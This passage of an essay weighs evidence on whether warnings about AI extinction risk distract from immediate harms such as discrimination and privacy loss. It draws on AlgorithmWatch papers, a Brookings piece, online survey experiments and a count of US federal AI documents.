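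AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, accuses the industry of encouraging this. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research. The tobacco companies cast doubt on present harm, whereas he argues that AI companies warn of a much greater future harm, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control their inventions.

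Kayser-Bril's main example is the EU's AI Act. In September 2023, during the negotiations, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. She then praised voluntary rules in the United States, and he says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. The order of events fits his explanation but doesn't show that the warning caused that push. The EU still passed the Act with rules for general-purpose models, which bind the companies whose heads had signed the warning.

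Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) are more moderate in AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to calculations in which the vast number of possible future people outweighs every present injustice. They also argue that human rights violations could erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against an existential threat. If so, protecting people's rights now would also reduce long-term risk.

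Others put present harms first because resources are limited. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommended spending most time and energy on more urgent risks, while continuing research on the misalignment of today's models. Part of its argument was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, even at the level of a human technician. That premise has held up poorly, since by August 2026 researchers were already using AI agents to carry out safety research.

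Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

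Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone. In the third experiment, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The first two experiments included only some of these questions.

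Reading headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause such harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they considered more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they would expect three or four to look significant by chance even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

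*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, states that the claim that concern about one AI risk distracts from others "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Participants in the study read a few headlines once, and years of news coverage could affect people differently.

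Warnings about extinction may also fail to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for campaign or policy groups, argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public action. They report that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

A survey of the public can't show how legislators' time or research money is divided between two dangers. A respondent can rate both highly without giving anything up, but a legislator who spends an afternoon on one can't spend it on the other.

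Hung and colleagues provide some evidence about American lawmakers and officials. They examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI, dating from January 2020 to January 2026. The table shows how many mentioned each risk and how many described measures against it in detail.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
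| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Misaligned AI | 38 | 10 |
| Power centralization | 21 | 1 |

Misaligned AI appears in fewer than 6% of the documents, so it has plainly not taken over the federal agenda. But the count combines the whole period into one figure, and it can't show whether privacy would have received more attention without warnings about extinction. A language model classified the documents, and a minor bill counts as much as a major executive order. The documents also leave out private meetings, where influence may matter more. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy's fellowship placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later helped lead the Senate's forums on AI. This shows that a funder worried about existential risk had access, but not that the forums neglected other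 harms.

The EU's recent record is mixed evidence for the claim that concern about misaligned AI distracts from immediate harms. The EU is enforcing its rules for general-purpose models but has postponed those for high-risk uses such as hiring, which fits the claim. But unfinished technical standards explain at least some of the delay, and the EU's ban on non-consensual sexual images addresses an immediate harm.

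The evidence on research money is thinner. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite estimates that safety accounts for no more than about 2% of AI publications. Safety research therefore can't have displaced much of AI research as a whole, but it could still have taken a large part of the much smaller funding for studying AI's harms. Finding out would require knowing what the donors would otherwise have funded.
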